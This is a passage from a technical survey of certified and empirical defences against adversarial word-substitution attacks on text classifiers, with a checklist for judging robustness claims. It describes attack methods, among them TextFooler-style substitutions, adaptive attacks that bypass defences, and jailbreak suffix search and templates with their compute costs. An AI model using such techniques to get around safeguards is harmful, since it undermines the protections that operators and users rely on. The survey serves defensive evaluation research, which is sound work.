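2. The layer has two units, a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂. The largest possible a combines the largest x₁ with the smallest x₂, giving 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and the smallest is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1. In the same way, b lies between 1.7 and 2.5.
3. The network replaces negative values with zero, so a now lies between 0 and 0.7.
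4. The final score is s = b − 2a − 0.5, and the review counts as positive if s is above zero. The lowest possible score is 1.7 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the highest is 2.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.0.

The lowest score is negative, so IBP cannot certify the review. Yet all three words give a positive score.

| | a | b | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "superb" | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| "terrific" | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
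| Range from IBP | 0 to 0.7 | 1.7 to 2.5 | −0.2 to 2.0 |

IBP never certifies a text if a permitted substitution can change the model's prediction, but it can fail to certify a safe text. In this example, it combined the highest a with the lowest b, although they occur at different corners of the box and no word lies at either corner.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

For a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights w₁, w₂, … and adds them up, the width of the output range is

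|w₁| · (width of input 1) + |w₂| · (width of input 2) + …

The minus signs disappear, so uncertainty in one input never cancels uncertainty in another, even when both come from the same word. In the example, each input had a width of 0.4, and each unit's range had a width of 0.8 before clipping at zero. If every unit had two inputs with weights of 1 or −1, the width would double at each layer. After ten layers it would be 0.4 × 2^10, or about 410, which is too wide to be useful for telling a positive score from a negative one.

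For this reason, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT. An LSTM has a similar problem even with one layer, because it processes a text word by word and each step inherits the uncertainty from the previous one.

Training can tighten the bounds considerably. IBP gives an upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions of a text, and Jia and colleagues train the classifier to lower

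(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper limit on the loss),

where κ sets how much the limit counts. They start with tiny boxes and enlarge them during training, since using full-size boxes from the start cost the CNN five points of certified accuracy. They also train a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without it, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews they used for tuning.

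The table gives their results on 1,000 long film reviews. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures in each row.

| Model and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The two figures for the CNN trained with IBP are less than a point apart, so we know its worst-case accuracy almost exactly. The worst-case accuracy of the CNN trained on altered copies could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%.

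The guarantee lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, so memorisation does not explain the drop. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might, but they do not settle on a cause. The network probably loses some of the accuracy because it has to give the same answer throughout each box, even though most points in a box don't correspond to any word.

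Huang and colleagues report smaller losses in clean accuracy with a limit of two or three edits per text. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.7% for synonyms in film-review sentences, from 79.8% to 74.2% for typos in the same sentences, and from 89.5% to 87.6% for typos in news items. They used a shape that reflects the limit on edits and is tighter than a box that lets every word change at once.

Once the classifier is trained, IBP needs only two forward passes per text, one for the lower limits and one for the upper. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews. However, each epoch of training took two to four times as long as usual.

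The choice of network is the harder constraint, because every operation needs its own rule for turning input ranges into output ranges. The rule above covers weighted sums, but an LSTM also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. If one lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 5, their product lies between −5 and 10, the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. The attention layers in transformers need this multiplication rule and another for softmax. Jia and colleagues derived both, but applied them only to a small attention model. BERT's word pieces are another obstacle, because a one-piece word and a two-piece synonym do not fit into the same box.

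### SAFER: a guarantee from vote counts

*SAFER* uses randomised smoothing, which does not rely on the network's internals. It replaces every word at random in thousands of copies of the input and derives a guarantee from the vote among the model's predictions.

The synonym set S(x) contains the words an attacker may substitute for a word x. The perturbation set P(x) contains the words SAFER may draw in place of x, each with equal probability. P(x) can be much larger than S(x), and a word and its synonyms must have perturbation sets of the same size.

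Suppose the sets for "wonderful" and "terrific" have 100 words each and share 95. If an attacker replaces "wonderful" with "terrific", SAFER still draws a shared word 95% of the time, and each shared word is as likely as before. The attacker can therefore affect only 5% of the copies.

The overlap of a word is this share for the attacker's best choice of synonym:

overlap(x) = the smallest value of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)| over all x′ in S(x),

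where the bars count the words in a set. SAFER draws each word independently, so the shares multiply across the text. The part of the distribution that an attacker can affect is at most

q = 1 − overlap(x₁) · overlap(x₂) · … · overlap(x_L).

If the attacker may change only R of the L words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps.

Let g₁ be the share of copies that get the top label and g₂ the share that get the runner-up. In the worst case, every copy the attacker can affect moves from the top label to the runner-up. The top label then has g₁ − q and the runner-up g₂ + q. The top label still wins if

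g₁ − q > g₂ + q, which is the same as g₁ − g₂ > 2q.

The lead must therefore exceed twice q. For a text with three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, q is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.097, so the lead must be more than 0.194. If the copies split 92 to 8, the lead is 0.84 and SAFER certifies the text. If they split 58 to 42, the lead is 0.16 and SAFER can't certify the text, because an attacker might shift the split to about 48 to 52.

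The lead can never exceed 1, so a text with q of 0.5 or more cannot get a certificate even if every copy gets the same label. If every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.95, q is 0.487 for a text with 13 replaceable words and 0.512 for one with 14. Limiting the attacker to five changes would keep q to at most 0.23, however long the text was.

SAFER also has to estimate the shares from a sample. With 5,000 copies and two labels, the observed lead must exceed 2q by about 0.046, which lowers the limit in the last example from 13 words to 12. With this margin, SAFER has at most a 1% chance of certifying a text that fails the test, so its certificate is a statistical guarantee, unlike IBP's.

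SAFER can handle film reviews with hundreds of words despite these limits because of how it builds the perturbation sets. It links words into groups through chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than K words, every member gets the whole group as its perturbation set. The overlap is then exactly 1, so the word adds nothing to q. For these words, SAFER has the same effect as synonym encoding, because the random copies do not depend on which member of the group the text contained.

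Larger groups need the cap of K words. When Jia and colleagues followed every chain in their own neighbour lists, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". For a word in a group of more than K words, SAFER uses only the K most similar members, and the overlap can then be less than 1.

Raising K makes more overlaps equal or close to 1 but also makes the random copies less like the original text. The table shows both effects for a CNN on film reviews.

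| Words in each perturbation set (K) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Increasing the set size to 100 words raises certified accuracy by 15.6 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Beyond that size, the copies lose so much meaning that the classifier gets fewer of them right. Certified accuracy then falls, even though the gap between it and clean accuracy keeps shrinking.

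In the same tests, certified accuracy with IBP was 79.7% using Jia and colleagues' method and 78.7% using Huang and colleagues', so SAFER is only slightly ahead with a CNN. Its advantage is that it also works with BERT, where it reached 87.35%. TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1% on the same collection. SAFER's guarantee is strong because it holds even if the attacker changes every word, but it only covers substitutions from SAFER's synonym sets. *SAFER* leaves words outside those sets to future work.

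Certified accuracy was much lower on a harder task, assigning Amazon reviews one of five labels, where it was 24.9% with SAFER and at most 14.0% with IBP.

SAFER trains the classifier on randomly altered texts, which needs no special bounds, and training on film reviews took 10 epochs, compared with 60 for IBP. But each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, while IBP needs two passes. *SAFER* also proves that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone, so a tighter certificate needs more information about the model or a different kind of noise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, apply the same overlap bound to search results to guarantee that no substitution lifts a document into the top few.

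### Text-CRS: reordering, insertion and deletion

Randomised smoothing can cover other edits if the random changes resemble them. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four types of edit.

- For **substitution**, they replace words with random synonyms and choose close synonyms more often than distant ones.
- For **reordering**, they divide the text into groups of words and shuffle each group.
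- For **insertion**, they shuffle the whole text and add random numbers from a bell curve to the embeddings.
- For **deletion**, they shuffle the whole text and blank out some embeddings at random.

Each certificate comes with a radius, the total amount of change it covers. For substitution, the closest synonym of a word counts as 1, the second closest as 2, and so on, and the attacker's total must not exceed

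the larger of ln(g₁/g₂) / 2ε and −ln(1 − g₁ + g₂) / ε.

Here ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in the noise. With 50 synonyms, ε is 0.1, and a 92 to 8 split gives a radius of −ln(0.16)/0.1 = 18.3. This covers 18 words replaced with their closest synonyms, or four words replaced with their fourth closest. A 58 to 42 split gives a radius of 1.7, which covers one word replaced with its closest synonym. SAFER's default test gives only a yes or no for an attacker who may change every word, so a radius is more informative when a text narrowly fails that test.

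The next table shows certified accuracy for BERT on 500 long film reviews. Undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91.5% on the full test set.

| Edit | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 89.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Deletion | 91.4% | 89.2% |

Shuffling the words hardly matters, probably because a review's sentiment depends much more on its words than on their order. The figures look better than SAFER's, but Zhang and colleagues do not give the radius at which they hold. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and eventually reaches zero. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers the accuracy shown in the right-hand column. The table is therefore better evidence that BERT can classify noisy text than that it can withstand many edits.

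Strong noise also makes training difficult. With the highest level of insertion noise, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 50%, no better than guessing. It rose to 84% when training started from a model already trained on weak noise. Certifying a text takes about 100,000 noisy copies, 20 times as many as SAFER uses.

### CluCERT: certificates for chat models

A developer who can only send prompts to a commercial chat model cannot use IBP or add noise to the embeddings. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates certificates from the model's replies alone.

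1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. It makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text. In each, it keeps a random selection of the words and replaces the rest with synonyms from WordNet or from neighbouring word vectors.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and discards those outside the largest group.
4. The chat model answers the remaining copies, and CluCERT takes a vote.
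5. It finds the largest number of changed words for which the top answer's lead still exceeds 2γΔ.

Δ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one word the attacker has changed. If the shortened text has ten words and each copy keeps three, Δ is 0.3 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. γ is the highest probability that such a copy changes the model's answer. With γ = 1, certifying the answer against one changed word requires a lead of more than 0.6, and no lead is large enough to certify it against two.

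Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, on shortened texts. Their average certificate covered 3.51 changed words on news items, 1.58 on film-review sentences and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. RanMASK, which derives its guarantee from masked copies of the text, averaged 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 words on the same texts.

These radii are better read as estimates than as proofs. Nobody can measure γ directly, so CluCERT substitutes the top answer's share of the vote, which assumes that a changed word and the model's answer are roughly independent. In the ten-word example, a 78 to 22 split gives a lead of 0.56. That exceeds the 0.47 required for one change when γ = 0.78, but it is not enough when γ = 1.

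The proof also assumes that a replaced position gets the same new word whether or not the attacker changed it, but a synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original. Finally, the radius applies only to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, and an edit could change which words the language model keeps.

CluCERT took about a seventh of the time of SelfDenoise, an earlier method that asks a language model to fill in masked words. It still needs up to 1,000 calls to the chat model per input, or up to two million for the 2,000 inputs in each test collection. That is practical for an evaluation, but a service could not practically make up to 1,000 calls for every message it receives.

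### Growth bounds on slope and curvature

Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change anywhere in embedding space. Growth bound matrices (GBM), a method from 2025, calculate a limit M_j on the slope of the output with respect to each input number x_j. *S-GBT* adds a limit T_jk on the curvature, which measures how fast the slope for x_j changes as x_k changes. If a substitution changes the inputs by δ₁, δ₂, …, the output changes by at most

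Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs. Training adds the totals of M and T to the loss, so the network learns to respond more gently and evenly.

Replacing "wonderful" with "terrific" in the two-number example changes the inputs by 0.4 and 0.1. If the slope limits are 0.5 and 0.2, the first sum is 0.22. If every curvature limit is 0.3, the second term adds 0.04, for a total of 0.26.

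However, the slope limits already hold everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself and adding the second term only loosens it. A curvature term would tighten the bound if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text. Any benefit of S-GBT over GBM must therefore come from how the extra term affects training, which only experiments can show.

*S-GBT* reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%, but that figure was measured under an attack, not proved for each text. It also counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so it doesn't reflect the drop in clean accuracy that S-GBT causes, which is ten points in one case. Multiplying the reported figure by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack for all texts. The table gives this estimate for the PWWS attack, assuming that the GBM figures follow the same definition.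 Each cell gives GBM first, then S-GBT.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy | Correct texts that survive PWWS | Estimated accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film reviews | 90.2% / 79.4% | 76.3% / 80.3% | 69% / 64% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 89.6% / 88.4% | 76.8% / 86.1% | 69% / 76% |
| CNN, questions | 72.8% / 63.3% | 66.2% / 88.6% | 48% / 56% |
| LSTM, questions | 73.0% / 66.4% | 67.0% / 88.0% | 49% / 58% |

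The curvature term still helps in three of the four cases, by seven to nine points. On film reviews with the CNN, it makes the classifier worse both with and without an attack.

Like IBP, growth bounds need a separate derivation for each architecture. For a CNN, each curvature limit is the product of two filter weights and a constant that depends on the activation function. For an LSTM, the derivation has six cases, one for each pairing of the current word, the previous output and the network's memory. A CNN that replaces negative values with zero has no curvature almost everywhere, so the extra term has no effect. *S-GBT* therefore uses a smooth function instead. *S-GBT* reports no training times for its experiments, which ran on a single A100 GPU. There is no derivation yet for transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current chat models.

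## Testing whether a defence works

Most defences come without a certificate, so the evidence for them comes from tests in which researchers attack the defended classifier and count how many answers remain correct. The result depends on the test as well as the defence. Li and colleagues used the TextFooler attack on news items to test SAFER, which classifies copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in. They changed only the synonym lists or the way SAFER combined its results for the copies, but measured accuracies of 31.8%, 46.6% and 78.6%.

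A tester has to set the attacker's limits, choose what to compare, decide what the attacker can see and check the altered texts. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Setting the attacker's limits

In their benchmark, Li and colleagues set limits on similarity, synonyms, changed words and queries. An attack can make at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average film review. They chose the limits on synonyms and changed words by loosening each one until accuracy under attack almost stopped falling. This keeps the attacks strong but doesn't show whether the altered texts still mean the same to readers.

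A test is of little use if it limits the attack so tightly that almost any classifier would pass. BERT trained with A2T, for example, resisted A2T's own strict attack far better than it resisted TextFooler, whose limits are looser.

The limits on how far an attack may change a text's meaning and grammar usually affect its success rate more than the search method does. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler's greedy search and a genetic algorithm on short film reviews, each under the same two sets of limits. With TextFooler's own limits, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of reviews and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. With much stricter limits, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%.

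### Running the same attacks on every defence

The table gives the main results from Li and colleagues, all for BERT. Each cell shows accuracy on news items, then on long film reviews. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are two more methods that train on perturbed embeddings.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% / 92.1% | 19.1% / 10.3% | 23.5% / 5.3% | 27.2% / 5.8% |
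| Attacked texts added | 94.4% / 91.9% | 38.6% / 19.0% | 43.3% / 16.1% | 42.9% / 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% / 91.9% | 37.5% / 19.0% | 36.4% / 11.5% | 39.1% / 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% / 93.2% | 24.8% / 26.0% | 26.7% / 18.9% | 39.4% / 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% / 93.0% | 31.6% / 29.4% | 32.9% / 22.9% | 43.9% / 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% / 93.0% | 31.0% / 28.2% | 34.2% / 22.8% | 45.0% / 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% / 92.0% | 31.8% / 19.2% | 36.3% / 12.7% | 42.4% / 11.3% |
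| DNE | 93.9% / 90.4% | 28.7% / 28.0% | 28.2% / 26.5% | 42.4% / 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% / 87.8% | 28.2% / 19.4% | 37.0% / 14.1% | 32.7% / 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% / 91.5% | 31.8% / 39.5% | 41.2% / 40.0% | 39.3% / 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% / 92.3% | 37.9% / 22.0% | 45.0% / 18.0% | 49.5% / 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 93.2% | 51.5% / 45.3% | 55.9% / 42.9% | 41.8% / 39.9% |

FreeLB++ is clearly the best defence under TextFooler and TextBugger, but six of the other ten defences beat it under BERT-Attack on news. Adding attacked texts to the training set gave the second-best result under TextFooler on news, but raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack on film reviews. A developer who reported only the most favourable attack and dataset could make several of these methods appear to be the best.

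FreeLB++ is also the benchmark team's own method, and the team chose its settings with care. Under TextFooler on news, PGD reached 24.8% with its usual narrow bound, but 45.2% with a wide one in the team's separate experiment. The settings therefore account for about 20 of the 27 points between PGD and FreeLB++, and a comparison is fair only if the older methods get the same tuning as the new one.

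Small samples are another source of error. Each result under attack is based on 1,000 texts, so the margin of error is about three points either way. FreeLB++ and SAFER are therefore effectively tied on film reviews under BERT-Attack. With 100 texts, the margin is about ten points. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a successor to this benchmark that covers six datasets, Wang and Lin (2025) attack every text in the test sets instead of a sample.

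### Keeping the synonym lists separate

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all need a list of synonyms. In the main comparison, Li and colleagues built the attackers' lists from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' lists from ordinary word vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' lists included 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

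They then gave the defenders the attackers' lists. Each cell shows accuracy on news with separate lists, then with a shared one.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% → 93.8% | 31.8% → 46.6% | 41.2% → 55.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% → 93.4% | 28.7% → 44.9% | 28.2% → 42.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% → 91.4% | 28.2% → 39.0% | 37.0% → 44.2% |

Sharing the synonym list between attacker and defender raised scores under attack by 7 to 16 points. Many published results, including the main ones for SEM, come from tests with a shared source of synonyms. These tests measure how well a method works when its list matches the attacker's, but a real attacker can use any thesaurus or language model. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list.

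### Scores that hide the attacker's progress

SAFER and RanMASK can combine a model's predictions on randomly altered copies of a text by averaging the scores or by taking a vote. Li and colleagues tested both on news articles under the TextFooler attack, which cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 19.1%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
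| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 0.92 on all 100 copies of a text, and replacing one word lowers every score to 0.70. An attacker who can see the average score will notice the drop and keep the replacement. If the attacker can see only the votes, the count is 100 to 0 both times, so there is no sign that the replacement helped. TextFooler leaves a word unchanged if none of its synonyms lowers the score, so if the score is based only on votes, it discards replacements that would have helped once other words were changed too.

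This effect is large when few words are masked. With averaged scores, masking 5% of the words raised accuracy by only 2.4 points over no defence. Switching to voting, with the same classifier and masks, added another 47 points. With 90% of the words masked, voting added only 10 points. The copies differ more, so the votes are probably less often unanimous and give the attacker more information.

SAFER can therefore look weak or strong depending on how it is tested. With averaged scores and its own synonym list, it does worse than adding attacked texts to the training set, but with votes it beats FreeLB++ by 27 points. Voting makes attacks harder for someone who relies on scores, but a tester who wants to know how many adversarial examples remain should use averaged scores or a strong label-only attack. On undefended BERT with 50 queries per text, label-only attacks succeeded far more often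 than TextFooler.

Extreme confidence can hide a single classifier's scores in a similar way. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a trained classifier's logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 2 and the other label 0, and a replacement lowers the 2 to 1. At the usual temperature of 1, the probability of the correct label falls from 88% to 73%. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct label's logit falls from 200 to 100, and a computer using ordinary precision stores the probability as exactly 1 in both cases. Dividing by the temperature doesn't change the predicted label, but the attacker can no longer see which replacements help.

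They tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| The same, with very confident scores | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% | 33.7% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 32.5% |
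| Trained on DeepWordBug's texts | 87.1% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% | 34.7% |

Rescaling the classifier's scores, which changes none of its answers, beat every real defence in the table. Training can also rescale the scores by accident. When Raina and colleagues added a step to PGD that normalises gradients during training, the classifier became overconfident and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.9% to 58.0%. They found that most of these gains disappear when the attacker adjusts the temperature before searching, and they recommend checking for this in every robustness test.

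Changing the temperature during training, unlike changing it afterwards, affects what the classifier learns. Raina and colleagues report that a high training temperature improves robustness to unseen attacks. Wang and Lin found that this method and their own variant of it consistently did best in their classification tests.

### Unseen and adaptive attacks

Tests of a defence should also include attacks its developers did not use in training. In the last row of the table above, training on DeepWordBug's texts raised accuracy under DeepWordBug by 17 points, but by only 3 to 6 points under the other three attacks. Testing on DeepWordBug alone would have overstated the benefit against those other attacks several times over.

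Standard software doesn't solve this problem, because developers of newer defences already knew the attacks it includes. Wang and Lin point out that TextAttack, which many researchers use, includes only attacks developed before 2021, and that a rival library stops at 2020.

An adaptive attack is a more demanding test. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), testers should design it after the defence is final, use everything they know about the defence, and obey only the agreed limits on the attacker. If the developer then changes the defence, the testers need a new attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to a held-out test set, which stops being a fair test once developers have tuned their model on it.

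The right attack depends on the defence. An attack on synonym encoding might search for synonyms with different codes, and an attack on input randomisation might average the scores from repeated queries.

A common mistake is to attack the classifier first and add the defence afterwards. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on randomly altered texts. They then made eight copies of each input, replaced words in them with random synonyms, and combined BERT's scores for the copies. TextFooler's success rate on news fell from 85.0% to 3.9%. But TextFooler had searched for word changes that fooled the classifier without the copies, so the 3.9% measures how many altered texts the copies failed to repair. The paper acknowledges that an attack on the whole system might give a different result.

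Developers who do try an adaptive attack may not try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. They conclude that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its target. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent language model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Attacks in the original tests had success rates near zero. A single failed adaptive attack, such as the one against SmoothLLM, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

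Testers should also combine the attacks' results for each text, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends, and count the defence as failing on a text if any attack succeeds. On news texts, FreeLB++ had accuracies of 51.5%, 55.9% and 41.8% under the three attacks. Its accuracy against an attacker who tries all three is at most 41.8%, and could be much lower if the attacks succeed on different texts.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

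All the mistakes so far make a defence look stronger than it is, but invalid adversarial examples make it look weaker. If an attacker replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the classifier changes its answer from positive to negative, the new answer is correct, but the test counts it as an error.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, close to "not sure". They then raised the minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews. On four other datasets, the success rate fell from at least 86% to between 5% and 15%.

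Hauser and colleagues found that the quality is also poor because TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so the text can drift a little with every replacement. Comparing with the original instead lowered the attack's success rate on news from 85.0% to 25.0%.

WordNet's synonyms have a different weakness, because many fit only one sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS and found that only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

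How many altered texts count as valid depends on what human judges are asked. Hauser and colleagues showed people single replacements in context and asked whether each preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people to label whole reviews as positive or negative.

| Attack | Replacements that preserve meaning | Altered texts people labelled correctly |
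|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

People labelled 88.8% of the original texts correctly. They did about as well on texts changed by TextFooler, but little better than guessing on texts changed by BAE. A clumsy replacement can make a sentence in a film review read badly while leaving it clear that the reviewer disliked the film.

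Hauser and colleagues estimate from ratings of single replacements that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They multiply together the chances that each replacement is valid. For TextFooler that chance is 24%, so a text with two replacements has a 0.24 × 0.24 = 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1% chance. This measure is sensible if every word must keep its meaning, but far too strict if only the correct label has to stay the same.

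The wording of the question put to human judges also affects their ratings. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people judged whether the altered text was similar to the original, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar merely because they share most of their words. Results also vary by task. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that only 50% and 59% of altered financial sentences from two attacks kept their label. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure this.

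Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than published attacks suggest. They are probably right about word substitution. The 19.1% for undefended BERT on news is probably too low, because that benchmark's similarity limit of 0.84 is well below 0.98. But this doesn't make BERT safe from other edits, such as the free rewriting that worked on GPT-4o.

Invalid examples may also distort comparisons between defences. A defence that makes a classifier ignore wording changes gets credit for ignoring "baffling" as well as "terrific". Researchers could detect this by reporting results under both loose and strict limits and asking people to label a sample of the altered texts.

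How natural an attacked text has to look depends on the attacker's aim. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Such suspicion matters for a fake news story that has to convince readers, but less for a pirated document whose readers don't mind the changes.

Tests of chat models usually rely on an automatic judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to 50% on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies. An attack that makes thousands of attempts will eventually get a harmless reply that the judge marks as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for such errors. The correction multiplies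 the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, so 90% becomes 27% if that share is 30%.

The human labels cover only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which makes them an unusually hard test for the four judges. It also means the labels can't be used to estimate how many harmful replies that other judge missed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

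### Pricing the attack

A query limit counts all queries equally, but some attacks need far more computation per step than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations each jailbreak uses. A forward pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens, so a 100-token prompt takes about 1.4 trillion operations on a model with 7 billion weights. One step of suffix search tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which together take as much computation as about 131 forward passes, or 183 trillion operations. An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template needs only one reply from the model per attempt, plus a judge to check it.

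They plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent, and find how much computation it takes for half the requests to succeed. The table shows this amount in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | Suffix search | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 / 99% | 8.2 / 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 / 73% | 22.8 / 94% |
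| Qwen3-4B | not reached / 36% | 21.2 / 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 / 67% | 24.5 / 83% |

Suffix search took 20 times as much effort against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but templates took less than three times as much. A sensible attacker would use templates, so the first ratio is a poor measure of how safe the model is. Extra safety training cut the success rate of iterative rewriting on Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but made suffix search easier. The effort an attack needed also varied about fivefold between types of harmful request, which an average would not show.

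"Not reached" applies only to ten steps, or 1,280 candidate suffixes, whereas a full search uses about 256,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues also relied on an automatic judge and ran no adaptive attacks, so breaking these models may take less computation than they measured. The method is most useful for comparing attacks on one model and for checking whether a defence still works when the attacker can use more computation.

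### A checklist for robustness claims

- Look for the limits on similarity, synonyms, changed words and queries. If an undefended model keeps most of its accuracy under them, the test is too easy.
- Read accuracy under attack together with clean accuracy, and check the number of texts. With 200 texts, a difference of five points may be chance.
- Find out whether the developers tuned the competing defences as carefully as their own.
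- Check where both synonym lists came from. If they share a source, expect worse results against other attackers.
- If the defence takes votes or gives scores close to 100%, look for a test with averaged scores, an adjusted temperature or a label-only attack.
- Make sure the attacker searched against the complete, final system, including any detector or random copies.
- Look for an attack designed for this particular defence, preferably by someone other than its developers, and for a combined result that counts a text as lost if any attack succeeds.
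- See whether people checked that the altered texts kept their labels or, for a chat model, that the flagged replies were harmful.
- Check how much computation the attacker used, and whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

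## What each defence requires and costs

A defence that does well in tests can still be impractical if the developer doesn't have the classifier's weights, can't afford the training, or can't run the classifier 100 times for every message.

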